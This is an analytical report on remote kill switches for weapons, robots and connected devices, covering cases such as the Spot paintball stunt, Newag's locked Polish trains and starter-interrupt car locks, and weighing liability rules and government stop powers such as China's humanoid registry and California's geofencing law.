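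His main design was an operating lease. Each weapon would have an expiry date, and satellites would routinely send it coded renewals unless someone had stolen it. He thought engineers could build this with established methods for authenticating messages, and pointed out that American nuclear weapons already require an activation code. He also mentioned another analyst's suggestion that anti-aircraft missiles for Syrian rebels could contain a satellite positioning limit that would make them useless outside the war they were meant for.

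Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The army receiving the weapons could hold it, as a phone's owner does. The supplying government could keep it, which he called more radical, because the weapons would become a service that the supplier could withdraw. Or the UN Security Council could hold it and use it only after a vote. He expected vetoes to block most such votes, but thought the council might agree to act against a group like ISIS.

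A remote switch might disable a tank in battle. Tank crews start their vehicles without a key because losing a key under fire is worse than letting an intruder drive away. In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain responded to this concern by proposing a lease, which expires unless renewed, so that a hacker could at most keep a weapon working past its expiry date. That limit applies to a hacker who forges a renewal, but an enemy who jams the genuine renewals until the leases run out could disable the whole army.

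Zittrain accepted that no safeguard is foolproof against someone who physically possesses the weapon, but he thought a lock could still be worthwhile if breaking it took enough time and effort. He also worried that governments might export more weapons because they trusted the switches, which would leave the world worse off if the switches proved easy to break. Buyers who distrusted a supplier's switch might choose another supplier.

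Phones are a weak analogy for tanks. Phone locks reduce theft mainly by lowering resale prices, and they can do this even if skilled thieves unlock some of the phones. An insurgent who captures a tank wants to fire it, so every tank he unlocks is a failure of the switch. He may also have months to unlock it and help from a friendly government's engineers. A tank that locks by mistake could get its crew killed, which is far worse than the inconvenience of a locked phone. The stolen Tahoe is a closer comparison because its thief also wanted to use it, but OnStar had a working connection to the car and police officers watching it.

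### Spot and the paintball gun

In February 2021 the Brooklyn art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Boston Dynamics Spot it had bought for $74,500 and let strangers control the robot over the internet. Each person had two minutes to drive it around a makeshift gallery and shoot at the art. MSCHF wanted to show that a machine famous for its dancing videos could become a weapon for soldiers and police.

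Boston Dynamics knew about the plan in advance. MSCHF said the company had offered it two more Spots for free if it removed the gun, according to Inquirer Technology's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021). The group also warned viewers that its Spot might stop working because every Spot had a "backdoor override".

In Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, Boston Dynamics vice president Michael Perry said that the company couldn't directly turn off a robot remotely. It could revoke the licence of a robot used illegally or harmfully, which would cut it off from the server that provides periodic firmware updates, and the robot then "won't be active anymore". He didn't explain how soon that would happen, or what it would mean for a robot whose owner never connected it. Losing updates is a serious threat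 to a factory that expects to use a Spot for years, but much less serious for an art group that needs one for an afternoon.

The show went ahead on 24 February. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog?* reports that it ended with Spot failing to function correctly. In *Spot's Rampage*, MSCHF's programmer Matthew Rayfield recalls that the robot "didn't make it very long". Neither gives a cause. Gizmodo Australia wrote afterwards that Boston Dynamics could disable the robot remotely, but didn't report that the company had done so. Strangers were driving Spot around a room full of obstacles, which could have caused the breakdown, so the failure is not evidence that the company used a kill switch.

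Disabling the robot might also have backfired. Rayfield said before the show that a shutdown would bring "a whole second wave of press" and make people ask what the company didn't want them to see. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* argued that it is good for manufacturers not to control robots they have sold, because companies have used licence terms to erode the idea of ownership.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) now explicitly allow the company to "disable some or all Product functionality" if a customer intentionally uses Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or for any illegal purpose. The software licence also ends automatically in these cases. The same clause covers "unstructured" use in a home and non-academic use by a university that bought its robot at an academic discount, so it protects the company's pricing as well as guarding against armed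 robots. The clause doesn't require a court order or a hearing for the customer before the company acts.

### Other ways to keep robots from being misused

Other robot makers have relied on choosing their customers. After the paintball show, IEEE Spectrum interviewed executives at three companies, and prog.world's *Who is responsible for robots in the human world?* carries a translation. Péter Fankhauser, head of the Swiss company ANYbotics, said his firm worked so closely with its customers that it had decided against technical means of blocking misuse. Robert Playter, then head of Boston Dynamics, said customers who broke the terms would lose their warranty, updates and repairs. Futurism's *Who's responsible for all the robots among us?* noted that the company could also repossess a leased robot.

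Vetting can stop misuse before it begins, which a kill switch can't. Perry told Digital Trends that he had turned down a lucrative sale to a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten its visitors. But vetting works best when a company sells expensive machines to a few customers it knows. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the third company, expected its close scrutiny of customers to change as robots became cheaper and more versatile. A company that ships tens of thousands of humanoids can't know every buyer, and it has no say when a buyer resells the robot.

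In October 2022 all three companies signed a pledge with Agility Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, as Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) reported. The signatories promise in Boston Dynamics' *An Open Letter to the Robotics Industry and our Communities* not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". They also promise to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of robots being armed, but they don't commit to a remote stop or any other particular feature.

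Military Times' *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen?* (2022) was sceptical of the pledge's words "when possible", and noted that Ghost Robotics, which had not signed, had exhibited a robot dog with a rifle on its back the year before. The pledge binds only the six companies that signed it, and a customer can still attach a gun after buying a robot.

The technical features turned out to be difficult. Nearly three years after the paintball show, Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*, told US senators that Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone had armed it. The company, one of the most experienced in the field, had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking". He suggested that the government fund research or offer a prize. He also asked who should have access to a robot's emergency stop if not everyone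 does, and how to keep it from "bad actors".

### When the target is the owner

The experience with phone locks applies most directly to stolen robots. A burglar might prefer to use a stolen robot, since the police could trace his own to him. If the owner could lock the stolen robot as easily as a phone, the burglar would have to use a robot registered in his own name or find one without a lock. This would protect the owner and the burglar's victims, and neither the manufacturer nor the government would need the power to overrule an owner.

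The comparison with vaccination fails when the owner is the criminal. Suppose a thief can sell an unlocked phone for $300 and a locked one for $50 in parts. If 90% of phones have locks and he can't tell which, the average theft brings him $75. He may then give up, which also protects the 10% of people without a lock, whereas a thief who could recognize unlocked phones would target them. An owner planning a burglary with a robot can find out whether it has a kill switch. If 10% of robots on sale don't, he can buy one of those, and the switches in the other 90% make no difference to him.

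California could let people opt out of the phone lock because an owner who does so mainly puts his own property at risk. A robot owner who opted out of a switch meant to restrain him would put other people at risk, so a law against misuse would have to make the switch compulsory. He would also have years alone with the robot in which to remove the switch, much longer than a thief usually keeps a phone before trying to sell it.

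Someone other than the owner would also have to decide what counts as misuse. A phone's owner knows that the phone is missing and needs nobody's permission to lock it. Boston Dynamics wrote the rules for using Spot and knew the buyer, the date and exactly what MSCHF intended to do, but two days before the show Perry still said it was "unclear" whether a paintball gun broke the rules.

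## What have manufacturers done with the power to disable what they sold?

A manufacturer that can disable an armed robot can also disable one whose owner has missed a payment or taken it to a rival workshop. Few customers commit crimes with their machines, but nearly all come to depend on them, so a manufacturer has far more chances to use that power to make money than to stop a crime.

### What a switch is worth to the seller

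Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. Before a sale, competition between sellers limits what any of them can ask. Afterwards, the buyer has paid for a machine that is useless if it stops, and whoever can stop it can demand new terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the standard account in 1978, writing about companies that invest in equipment to serve one partner. The partner can extract at most the difference between the equipment's value in serving that partner and its value in its next best use.

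A kill switch can make that difference large. Suppose a warehouse has bought 20 robots for $400,000 and spent $100,000 on rearranging its shelves and training its staff. If the manufacturer threatens to disable the robots, the warehouse can either pay or start again with another make for about $500,000, so it would do better to pay any sum below that. Selling the old robots wouldn't help much, because a disabled robot is worth little more than its parts. Without the switch, the manufacturer could still refuse to supply repairs and updates, but the robots would keep working while the warehouse looked for help elsewhere.

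Contracts limit hold-up if they fix the terms in advance and a court will enforce them quickly. Reputation limits it too, since a company that exploits one customer may lose others if they hear about it and can switch to another supplier. But reputation is a poor safeguard when the company is nearly bankrupt, has few competitors or can pass off a deliberate lock as a breakdown.

Hold-up can do harm even if the manufacturer never disables anything, because a threat may be enough to make a customer give in. Customers who give in have little reason to publicise it. Others protect themselves by buying fewer robots or keeping old equipment in reserve. Armies also worry about being cut off, as Ukraine's did once it relied on the satellite internet service Starlink. A manufacturer can gain by convincingly giving up the power to disable its machines, because buyers will pay more for a machine that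 nobody else can disable.

### The trains that wouldn't start

In 2022 a regional railway in Lower Silesia, Poland, sent some of its Impuls trains for maintenance to an independent workshop, SPS, instead of to their manufacturer, Newag. Afterwards the trains wouldn't start. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who copied the software from the trains' controllers and worked out what it did. In late 2023 they went public with their conclusion that someone had deliberately programmed the trains to lock.

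According to iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks*, the original lock apparently counted the days a train stood idle and disabled it after ten, a limit that a train in a workshop easily reaches. Two other trains locked while waiting for space at SPS, which undermined Newag's explanation that the workshop had damaged the trains. Newag restarted both without saying what it had done, and the researchers later found that their limit had gone up to 21 days. Some trains also compared their satellite position with the locations of known workshops. One batch shut down when passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, which left passengers stranded.

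Another train locked itself according to the date. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes how it stopped on 21 November, recovered on 1 December, stopped again on 21 December and recovered on 1 January. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021.

The conditions that triggered these locks were already in the train and nobody had to send it a message, so the locks were not strictly remote kill switches. The effect on the railway was much the same, though, and the cause was harder to find. A law requiring manufacturers to record every stop order would not have covered these locks.

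Dragon Sector's Michał Kowalczyk told iFixit that Newag had been charging about €25,000 to unlock a train. iFixit, which sells repair parts and campaigns for a right to repair, estimates that the market for servicing Impuls trains is worth about $40 million a year. If the allegation is right, this is a near-textbook case of hold-up. Disguising the lock also helps the manufacturer, because a railway that knew Newag had locked its trains would be furious, but one that thought SPS had broken them would pay Newag and stop using SPS.

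In a statement quoted in Railway Technology's *The story of the great Polish train hack*, Newag called the allegation slander by competitors and said it had never put deliberate failures into its software. Its president, Zbigniew Konieczek, suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the trains. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025), a white paper on the affair, disclaims responsibility for faults caused by unauthorised interference. It also warns that publishing ways to hack the trains' controllers endangers passengers, because other manufacturers' trains use the same controllers.

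Newag's lawsuit weakens part of this defence. According to Woźniak, Newag asserts in the suit that the researchers installed no modified software, so they can't have added the locks. Some other intruder could have, but Newag has not named one or explained how its technicians got the locked trains moving again. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy. wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* reports that Newag has since commissioned an audit from an academic expert who, the company says, did not confirm that the locks exist. The researchers' account explains the dates, the places and the unlocking, and is much more convincing than Newag's.

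Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two Polish courts, neither of which had ruled by May 2026. It is seeking about 6.45 million złoty in Warsaw, over copyright and unfair competition, and 5.1 million in Gdańsk, over unfair competition and damage to its reputation. The claims total more than $3 million. The Warsaw case opened on 28 August 2024, when the judge refused Newag's request to hold it in private. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, by Krechetov and Savenkova, reports that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains were out of use. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) notes that Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices. In May 2026 Newag was also asking parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who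 had raised the affair there, so that it could take her to court too.

The copyright claim depends on what counts as correcting an error. The European Union's Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful buyer of a program may decompile it, which means turning it back into readable code, to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error, because they unlocked the trains by changing a stored value without changing the program.

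The researchers did not alter the train's software, even to remove the calendar lock that was part of it, because the train would then have needed a new safety certificate before it could carry passengers. Similarly, if a law requires certified software in robots that work near people, an owner who removes an unfair lock may have a working robot that he can't legally use.

### The vacuum cleaner that stopped reporting home

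An engineer who goes by Harishankar noticed that his $300 robot vacuum, an iLife A11, was constantly sending logs and other data to its manufacturer. He blocked the servers that received the data but left the update servers reachable. The vacuum worked for a while and then wouldn't turn on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum*, a service centre found nothing wrong and sent it back, and it ran for a few days at home before dying again. After this had happened several times, the centre said the warranty had expired and refused to take the vacuum.

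Harishankar took the vacuum apart and found a command in its log, timestamped at the moment it had stopped. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it worked. His explanation also accounts for the visits to the service centre. *Robot Phone Home or Else* (Williams, 2025) points out that the vacuum could report to its manufacturer from there, and the technicians' reset would have wiped the command.

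The evidence comes from one owner reading his own machine's log. It is fairly good evidence that a command disabled the vacuum, because undoing the command made it work again, but it is much weaker evidence of a motive. Harishankar left open whether somebody had meant to punish him or a program had automatically enforced a rule, and the Tom's Hardware report has no comment from iLife. A manufacturer can have legitimate reasons for wanting data, such as spotting a battery that is about to fail, but it could then tell the owner why the machine has stopped, whereas Harishankar had to take his vacuum apart to find out.

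An operating lease could have the same effect without anyone sending a command. If a robot has to upload its recordings at each renewal and its owner blocks the upload, the robot will stop working when the lease runs out. Manufacturers are probably more tempted to require uploads from humanoids than from vacuums, because they want recordings of household work to train their next models.

### Cars that stop when a payment is late

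A starter-interrupt device lets a lender or car dealer prevent a car from starting until the borrower pays. In September 2014 Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in The New York Times that about two million American vehicles had one. They described a mother in Las Vegas who needed to take her feverish daughter to an emergency room. She was three days late with a payment, and her lender had disabled the car and would not reactivate it until she paid more than $389.

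*The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019) explains that a remote lock on a financed car changes the bargaining between lender and borrower as well as the speed of collection. Sending someone to take a car away is expensive and awkward, so lenders usually waited until a borrower had missed two or more monthly payments, which left time to negotiate. A remote lock costs almost nothing to use, and some lenders use it within days. It also gives the lender power out of proportion to the debt, because someone who needs the car today to keep a job may pay the car lender before the landlord or the pharmacy.

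Crootof cites reports of people stranded in dangerous neighbourhoods and of cars that lost power while idling at an intersection. A lender can cause this without intending to, because its computer has a record of the late payment but not of where the borrower is or what she is about to do.

Lenders have a serious argument for devices that let them disable a car remotely. A lender who expects a borrower to keep driving without paying will charge more or refuse the loan, so the devices let some people with poor credit get a car at all. They also avoid confrontations between borrowers and repossession agents, in which people occasionally get hurt. The same reasoning would apply to a family that could only get a $20,000 home robot on credit. How much of the lender's saving reaches borrowers depends on competition between lenders, and people with poor credit often have few lenders to choose from.

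A lock that takes effect only after a month and several warnings would preserve most of this benefit, since the lender only needs to be able to stop the car eventually. The delay would also give the borrower time to show that she had paid.

### When the company closes or changes hands

Moxie was a robot that an American company, Embodied, sold to help children practise social skills such as taking turns and making eye contact. It cost about $800 and needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In late 2024 Embodied ran out of money and told families it was closing, which meant the robots would stop talking. Parents posted videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save their friend.

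Nobody at Embodied wanted to disable the robots. But a robot that needs a company's servers is in effect leased, because it stops working when nobody is left to run them. Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the closure and offered software called OpenMoxie that let families run their own servers. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, regard this as damage control, because it came at the last minute and most families lacked the skill to use it.

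In one survey, 72 American adults watched a four-minute compilation of the children's reactions, then answered questions about who was responsible and whether such a service should have to continue after a company closes. About as many opposed requiring this as supported it, and many were unsure. The survey is too small to measure public opinion, but the level of opposition is striking because a video of crying children probably raised support for continuing the service.

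Supporters mostly wanted the developers to release a final version of the software that could do basic tasks without a server, or to let owners run their own servers. Some suggested that customers pay $10 a month, or that the government buy the company. Opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills. Others thought that the attachment was unhealthy to begin with, or that losing a robot, like losing a pet, was a lesson in grief. Democrats tended to blame the company and Republicans the parents, but each group was so small that this is only suggestive.

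Yang and colleagues propose requiring companies to plan for their own failure before they sell anything, through insurance, money held by a third party or a documented handover plan. They don't recommend making companies provide service forever. Customers would pay for the protection in the purchase price, which answers the opponents' question about the bills. The proposal would suit a care robot at least as well as a child's companion.

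Bankruptcy can also give the switch to a new owner. The servers, secret keys and update channel are assets, and whoever buys them can disable every robot that still accepts those keys. When iRobot, the American maker of Roomba vacuums, filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, it planned to be taken over by Picea, the Chinese company that manufactured its robots and had become its main lender. iRobot said its app would keep working, and a change of owner is not an abuse. But people who had bought a Roomba from an American company had no say in who would control the robot's updates.

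An ordinary takeover has the same effect, but bankruptcy adds a danger. Whoever runs the sale must raise money for creditors, so the keys may go to the bidder who expects to earn the most from them. American bankruptcy courts can also let a buyer take assets free of many earlier claims, so the old company's promise never to disable its robots might not bind the buyer. Even an owner who trusts the manufacturer therefore has reason to ask what happens to the keys if the company fails.

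### What courts and legislators have done

A French bank rented out batteries for electric cars that its customers had bought or leased separately. Its standard terms allowed it, after giving notice, to remotely block a battery from charging if it ended the rental early for cause. A consumer association challenged the clause, and in October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held it invalid in consumer contracts.

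The court's main concern was who would have to sue. An owner who wants rented property back from an unwilling customer normally has to go to court. The clause instead let the bank block the battery and left the customer to sue to get it working again. It could do this even if he disputed its right to end the contract, perhaps because he had withheld payment over a fault in the battery. The court also gave weight to the customer's dependence on the battery, since he couldn't replace it with another company's. Blocking it therefore disabled a car that was worth far more than the battery and that he might need for work.

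This is close to what economists call hold-up, and the remedy addresses it. If the bank has to persuade a judge before it blocks the battery, the customer can keep driving during the dispute, and the bank can't use his need for the car to pressure him. The ruling concerns standard terms in consumer contracts, so it doesn't prohibit remote disabling in general or settle what two companies may agree to.

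American law favors lenders more. Under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with variations, a lender with a claim on the goods can repossess them after a default without going to court, as long as nobody breaches the peace. The lender may also leave "equipment" in place and make it unusable. The Code's definition of equipment excludes consumer goods, so this permission clearly covers robots that a warehouse bought on credit but not those that a family did. The section gives lenders no rights against a customer who has paid in full.

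The rule against breaching the peace generally requires a human repossession agent to leave if the borrower objects. It does little to restrain remote disabling by radio signal, because the borrower has nobody to object to. Crootof cites a thought experiment by another legal scholar, Julie Cohen, in which a high-tech repossession team "beams" an item out of somebody's living room. Nobody has fought or forced a door, but it would be odd to say there had been no intrusion.

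Some states have added rules for cars. California requires used-car dealers who lend to their own customers to disclose a starter-interrupt device, to give a final warning at least 48 hours before using it, and, in an emergency, to let the buyer start the car for at least 24 hours after a shutdown. The emergency start would have helped the mother in Las Vegas. It would be less useful for a robot that somebody needs every day, because the emergency may begin with the shutdown and last until the robot works again.

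### Crootof's case for liability

When remote disabling injures someone, American law often leaves the victim without compensation. Crootof defines remote interference as a company's use of an over-the-air update to alter or deactivate a physical device, and identifies several obstacles to suing over it. The customer has usually agreed to the interference in the contract, which defeats claims that the company trespassed on the customer's property. The contract probably also limits the company's liability. And because a connected device is partly a product and partly a service, the warranties implied in a sale of goods may not fully apply.

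Courts can strike out grossly unfair contract terms, and they usually do not let a seller of consumer goods exclude liability for bodily injury. But LPE Project's *Introducing the Internet of Torts* explains that judges rarely object to limits on liability for property damage. Judges may also struggle to connect a remote deactivation with a later injury. If a deactivation makes a child reach hospital two hours late, the court has to work out how much of the harm the disease would have done anyway.

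Crootof proposes making companies liable more often. Courts would enforce fewer clauses that limit liability, and every sale of a connected device would carry an implied promise that the company will interfere with the device only in reasonable ways. Courts could also treat harmful interference as a kind of product defect, and some companies would owe their customers duties of loyalty and care like those of a trustee. She cites a precedent from the twentieth century, when mass manufacturing led courts to expand industry's liability after the Industrial Revolution had reduced it. Her *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* presents this history as a series of choices by judges and legislators about whom to protect.

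Liability could also discourage useful interference, such as a 2018 Tesla update, mentioned by Crootof, that shortened a car's braking distance by 19 feet. A standard of reasonableness would address most of this concern, because a company that repairs brakes has little to fear from it. Lenders would have more to fear, and some would pass the cost on to borrowers or stop lending to the riskiest. That loss has to be weighed against injuries whose cost now falls on people who could not afford to miss a payment.

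The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer that keeps control of a product after selling it, for example through updates, can be liable for defects that arise later, and contracts can't exclude this liability. If an update made a care robot drop its patient, the patient could claim compensation much more easily than before. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a farmer whose robots stopped at harvest time would still have to rely on the contract.

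### Is a manufacturer liable for not stopping a crime?

Suppose a neighbour sees the burglar's robot at work, identifies it and calls the manufacturer, which could stop it but does nothing. Can the householder sue the manufacturer? In American and English law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime, even when doing so would be easy. But a kill switch could bring a manufacturer within one of the exceptions.

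One exception depends on a special relationship with the person who does the harm. California's supreme court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The manufacturer has more control over the robot than a therapist has over a patient, and it knows about the danger after the neighbour's call. But its relationship with the owner may amount to one sale several years ago.

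A driver using Apple's video-calling app hit a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. Apple had patented a way to lock a phone's functions while its user was driving but had not put it into the phone. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a California appeal court held that Apple owed the family no duty and that the link between the phone's design and the crash was too remote. So a manufacturer is probably not liable merely because it could have built a switch. The case is less useful as a guide to the liability of a company that has built one and ignores a warning about a particular robot, because Apple knew nothing about that driver.

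A company can also take on a duty by offering protection, and can be liable if it then acts carelessly, especially if people relied on it. In February 2023 a thief in Illinois drove off in a Volkswagen with a two-year-old boy inside. When the sheriff's office asked Volkswagen's connected-car service to locate the car, a representative refused until somebody paid $150 to renew the subscription. Police found the boy safe by other means, and Volkswagen called the refusal a serious breach of its emergency procedure. A robot maker that advertises its ability to stop misuse invites the police and the public to rely on it in the same way, and will have more trouble arguing that it owed them no duty.

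Liability for false stops and liability for missed crimes need to match, or they will distort the manufacturer's decisions. Suppose a crime would cause $45,000 of harm and a false stop would cause $5,000. Stopping the robot then reduces the expected harm if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real, because at 10% the expected harm is $4,500 whether or not the robot is stopped. A manufacturer that has to pay for both kinds of mistake has reason to follow the same rule. If its contracts exclude liability for false stops but victims of crime can sue, it does best to stop the robot at every alarm, however weak. If only the owners can sue, it does best never to stop a robot.

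Even well-matched liability could push manufacturers into watching their customers, because a company liable for crimes it could have detected will want to detect them. Others would avoid the duty by building robots they can't stop. Legislators could reduce both effects by making a manufacturer liable only if it ignores a court order or a specific, credible report about an identified robot. The manufacturer would then need staff available at all hours to receive these orders and reports, but it would not have to monitor customers' homes.

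## What can governments do when they can order robots stopped?

A government can stop robots without its own secret keys if the law makes manufacturers obey official orders. An official makes the decision, and the company's engineers send the command. Most companies will comply, because a government can fine them, withdraw their licences or arrest their managers.

Governments also have different motives from manufacturers. A manufacturer that locks a customer's machine usually wants a payment, and has good reason to unlock it once the customer pays. A government may instead want the owner to stop organising a strike, in which case paying would not get the machine unlocked.

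### China's identity codes and draft standards

China makes nearly all of the world's humanoids and has gone further than any other country in registering them. In May 2026 a standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) opened a national registry, in which each humanoid has a 29-character identity code that it keeps from production to scrapping. At launch the registry covered more than 100 companies, 200 models and 28,000 robots, according to Global Times. Someone who meets a robot on the street can scan its code with a phone to see details such as its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

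The committee also published a management standard, which 周 (2026) describes in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The standard requires every humanoid sold or used in China to be on file in an official information system. A repairer who replaces a key part must first get authorisation, then link the robot to its code again and retest it. The committee's chairman, Xie Shaofeng, said one reason for these rules is that without trustworthy records, it is hard to tell whether the user or a defect caused an accident.

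On 2 December 2026, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments from 3 to 9 December. These are plans to write standards, so the detailed requirements are still to come. According to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), the ethics standard has an 18-month drafting period, and UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to write it. One of the other eight covers "whole-machine management" and another covers cryptography, while the rest deal with physical safety, charging equipment, electrical interference and data handling, according to Stan's *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (2026).

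The ethics standard has had the most publicity. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, summarise its planned contents, which include data protection, limits on emotional companionship and an identity code that nobody can alter. Their summary doesn't include a remote stop. The only switch they mention lets the user turn off the robot's emotional mode.

An identity code would help a government work out which robot to send a stop order to, but stopping the robot would also require a key that it accepts and a connection to reach it. A registry could become part of a kill switch if the law required manufacturers to disable any robot whose registration the state had withdrawn, or if robots had to renew an operating lease with the registry. Neither the management standard as 周 describes it nor the ethics standard as 周 and 张 summarise it includes such a rule.

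Some official language is broader than the rules. Yu Xiuming, vice president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Global Times that the standards enable "full-territory control" of humanoids. In context, he seems to mean the ability to trace and manage robots in every industry, but a government that wanted a kill switch could use the same phrase to describe it.

The planned cryptography standard deserves more attention than the identity code, because cryptography determines whose commands a robot will obey. Cheung (2025), in *New Military–Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem*, argues that making robot companies use Chinese cryptography embeds state control. That would follow if the standard also gave a state body the keys, or made robots accept a certificate that a state body issues. It doesn't follow from the choice of algorithm alone, because a ministry can require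 an algorithm without holding any company's keys. The provisions to look for when MIIT publishes the final text are therefore those on keys and certificates.

Separate ethical guidelines for robot research and development, issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology on 30 November, call for ways to intervene manually so that operations can be "suspended, adjusted or terminated", according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). Either an emergency stop on the robot's back or a remote stop button in a ministry would satisfy that wording.

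The repair rule may matter sooner than any of this. If a repairer needs authorisation to replace a key part, whoever grants it can keep a broken robot out of use by refusing. This is a slow and limited way to disable a fleet, but robots wear out, and it needs no radio signal.

### Clearing an area in California

California gives officials a much narrower power over driverless cars. Assembly Bill 1777, which the governor signed in September 2024, lets an emergency response official send an "emergency geofencing message" to a company that operates them. A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area inside it within two minutes of receiving the message. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

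Because the company sends the commands, the police need no direct access to the cars. Two minutes is too short for the company to check whether the emergency is real, let alone ask a judge. The limit applies to directing the fleet, but a car stuck in traffic with a passenger inside may need longer to leave the area.

The law tells companies to move their cars away because a stationary car can obstruct emergency crews and traffic. A remote kill switch would have made two situations in San Francisco worse. In 2023, the city's fire department complained about driverless cars that stopped in front of fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars halted at dark traffic lights and added to the congestion.

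An order to clear robotaxis from a street for firefighters is about as defensible as a state power over robots can be. It covers one area, the cars keep working elsewhere, and the owner loses some fares. But an official could send the same order before a demonstration, where a Waymo's cameras might film what the police do. The official could have an honest reason, since protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo cars in June 2025 and the company withdrew from the area. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether such an order was meant to protect the cars or prevent filming, unless the official had to record a reason that somebody later checked.

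### What internet shutdowns suggest about abuse

No government is known to have stopped robots in order to suppress opposition. The nearest evidence comes from internet shutdowns, in which a government orders a few telecommunications companies to cut off their customers. The companies operate the switch, but they need state licences, so they usually obey.

The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before, in its report *Emboldened offenders, endangered communities* (2025). Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 103 shutdowns, followed by protests with 74. The total includes blocks on single messaging services as well as complete blackouts, so it is a better measure of how often governments use the power than of how much harm they do with it. Myanmar (85) and India (84) account for 57% of the total,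 but the rest were spread across 52 other countries, which suggests the practice is widespread.

Governments have also used the power for much smaller purposes. Iraq and Syria have repeatedly cut off the internet to stop pupils from cheating in school exams. Once officials can give an order with almost no effort, they start using it for problems that nobody would have built the system to solve.

The most serious cases cover whole regions or countries. India cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, when it revoked the region's autonomy, and didn't restore high-speed mobile internet there until February 2021. Iran cut off nearly the entire country on 8 January 2026 as mass protests spread, which made it harder for people to report that security forces were killing protesters.

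A government that can stop robots could similarly halt every delivery robot in a district that elected a mayor it opposes, or the machines of a printing firm that produces opposition leaflets. It could also threaten to disable the robot that lifts an activist's father out of bed. This threat is the government version of hold-up, and it could keep many people quiet even if the government never attempted a coup.

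A robot stop would in one way be more tempting to a government than an internet shutdown, because it can target individual robots. Cutting off a city's internet also hurts the government's supporters, the banks and the tax office, which gives ministers some reason to hesitate. With a registry that links robots to owners, a government could stop a trade union's machines and leave those of the shop next door running, so it would face far fewer complaints.

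There are also reasons to expect less abuse than with internet shutdowns. Governments shut down the internet mainly to stop people from communicating and organising, and robots matter much less for that. People whose robots have stopped can still go online and tell others. Most countries also have too few robots today for a stop to put pressure on anybody. That protection will weaken as households and farms come to depend on robots, probably too gradually for legislators to notice when the power becomes dangerous.

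### Warrants, notice, appeal, compensation and expiry

Defenders of a state switch reply that governments already have dangerous powers, such as arresting people and searching their homes, and that the law restrains those powers well enough to make them worth having. The same restraints could apply to stop orders.

A warrant requires an official to persuade a judge first. The US constitution may already require one for stopping a robot. The Supreme Court defined a seizure of property in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it, and disabling a robot from a distance very probably qualifies. Police would then need a warrant or a recognised exception, such as an emergency. Requiring a warrant does little harm in a stalking case, where a judge has days to decide. But waiting for one during a burglary would often make the switch useless, so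 a law would have to let officials stop the robot first and go to a judge within, say, 24 hours.

Warrants also have to be specific, because a judge has to assess the evidence against each owner. Nobody can present evidence against every robot owner in a city, so an order to stop all the robots there needs some other check, such as a vote in parliament, or the law could prohibit it.

An expiry date on stop orders limits the damage when the other safeguards fail. The robot itself could check the date and start working again unless an official sends a new order. It would then restart if the official forgot, lost interest or preferred not to explain the order in court, whereas under an ordinary stop order the owner would have to press officials to release it.

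India still shuts down the internet often, despite rules that limit shutdowns. Since 2017 its regulations have required a committee to review each suspension within five working days. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about Kashmir, the Supreme Court held in January 2020 that the government may not suspend the internet indefinitely and must publish its orders. Later that year the government limited each order to 15 days. Access Now counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024.

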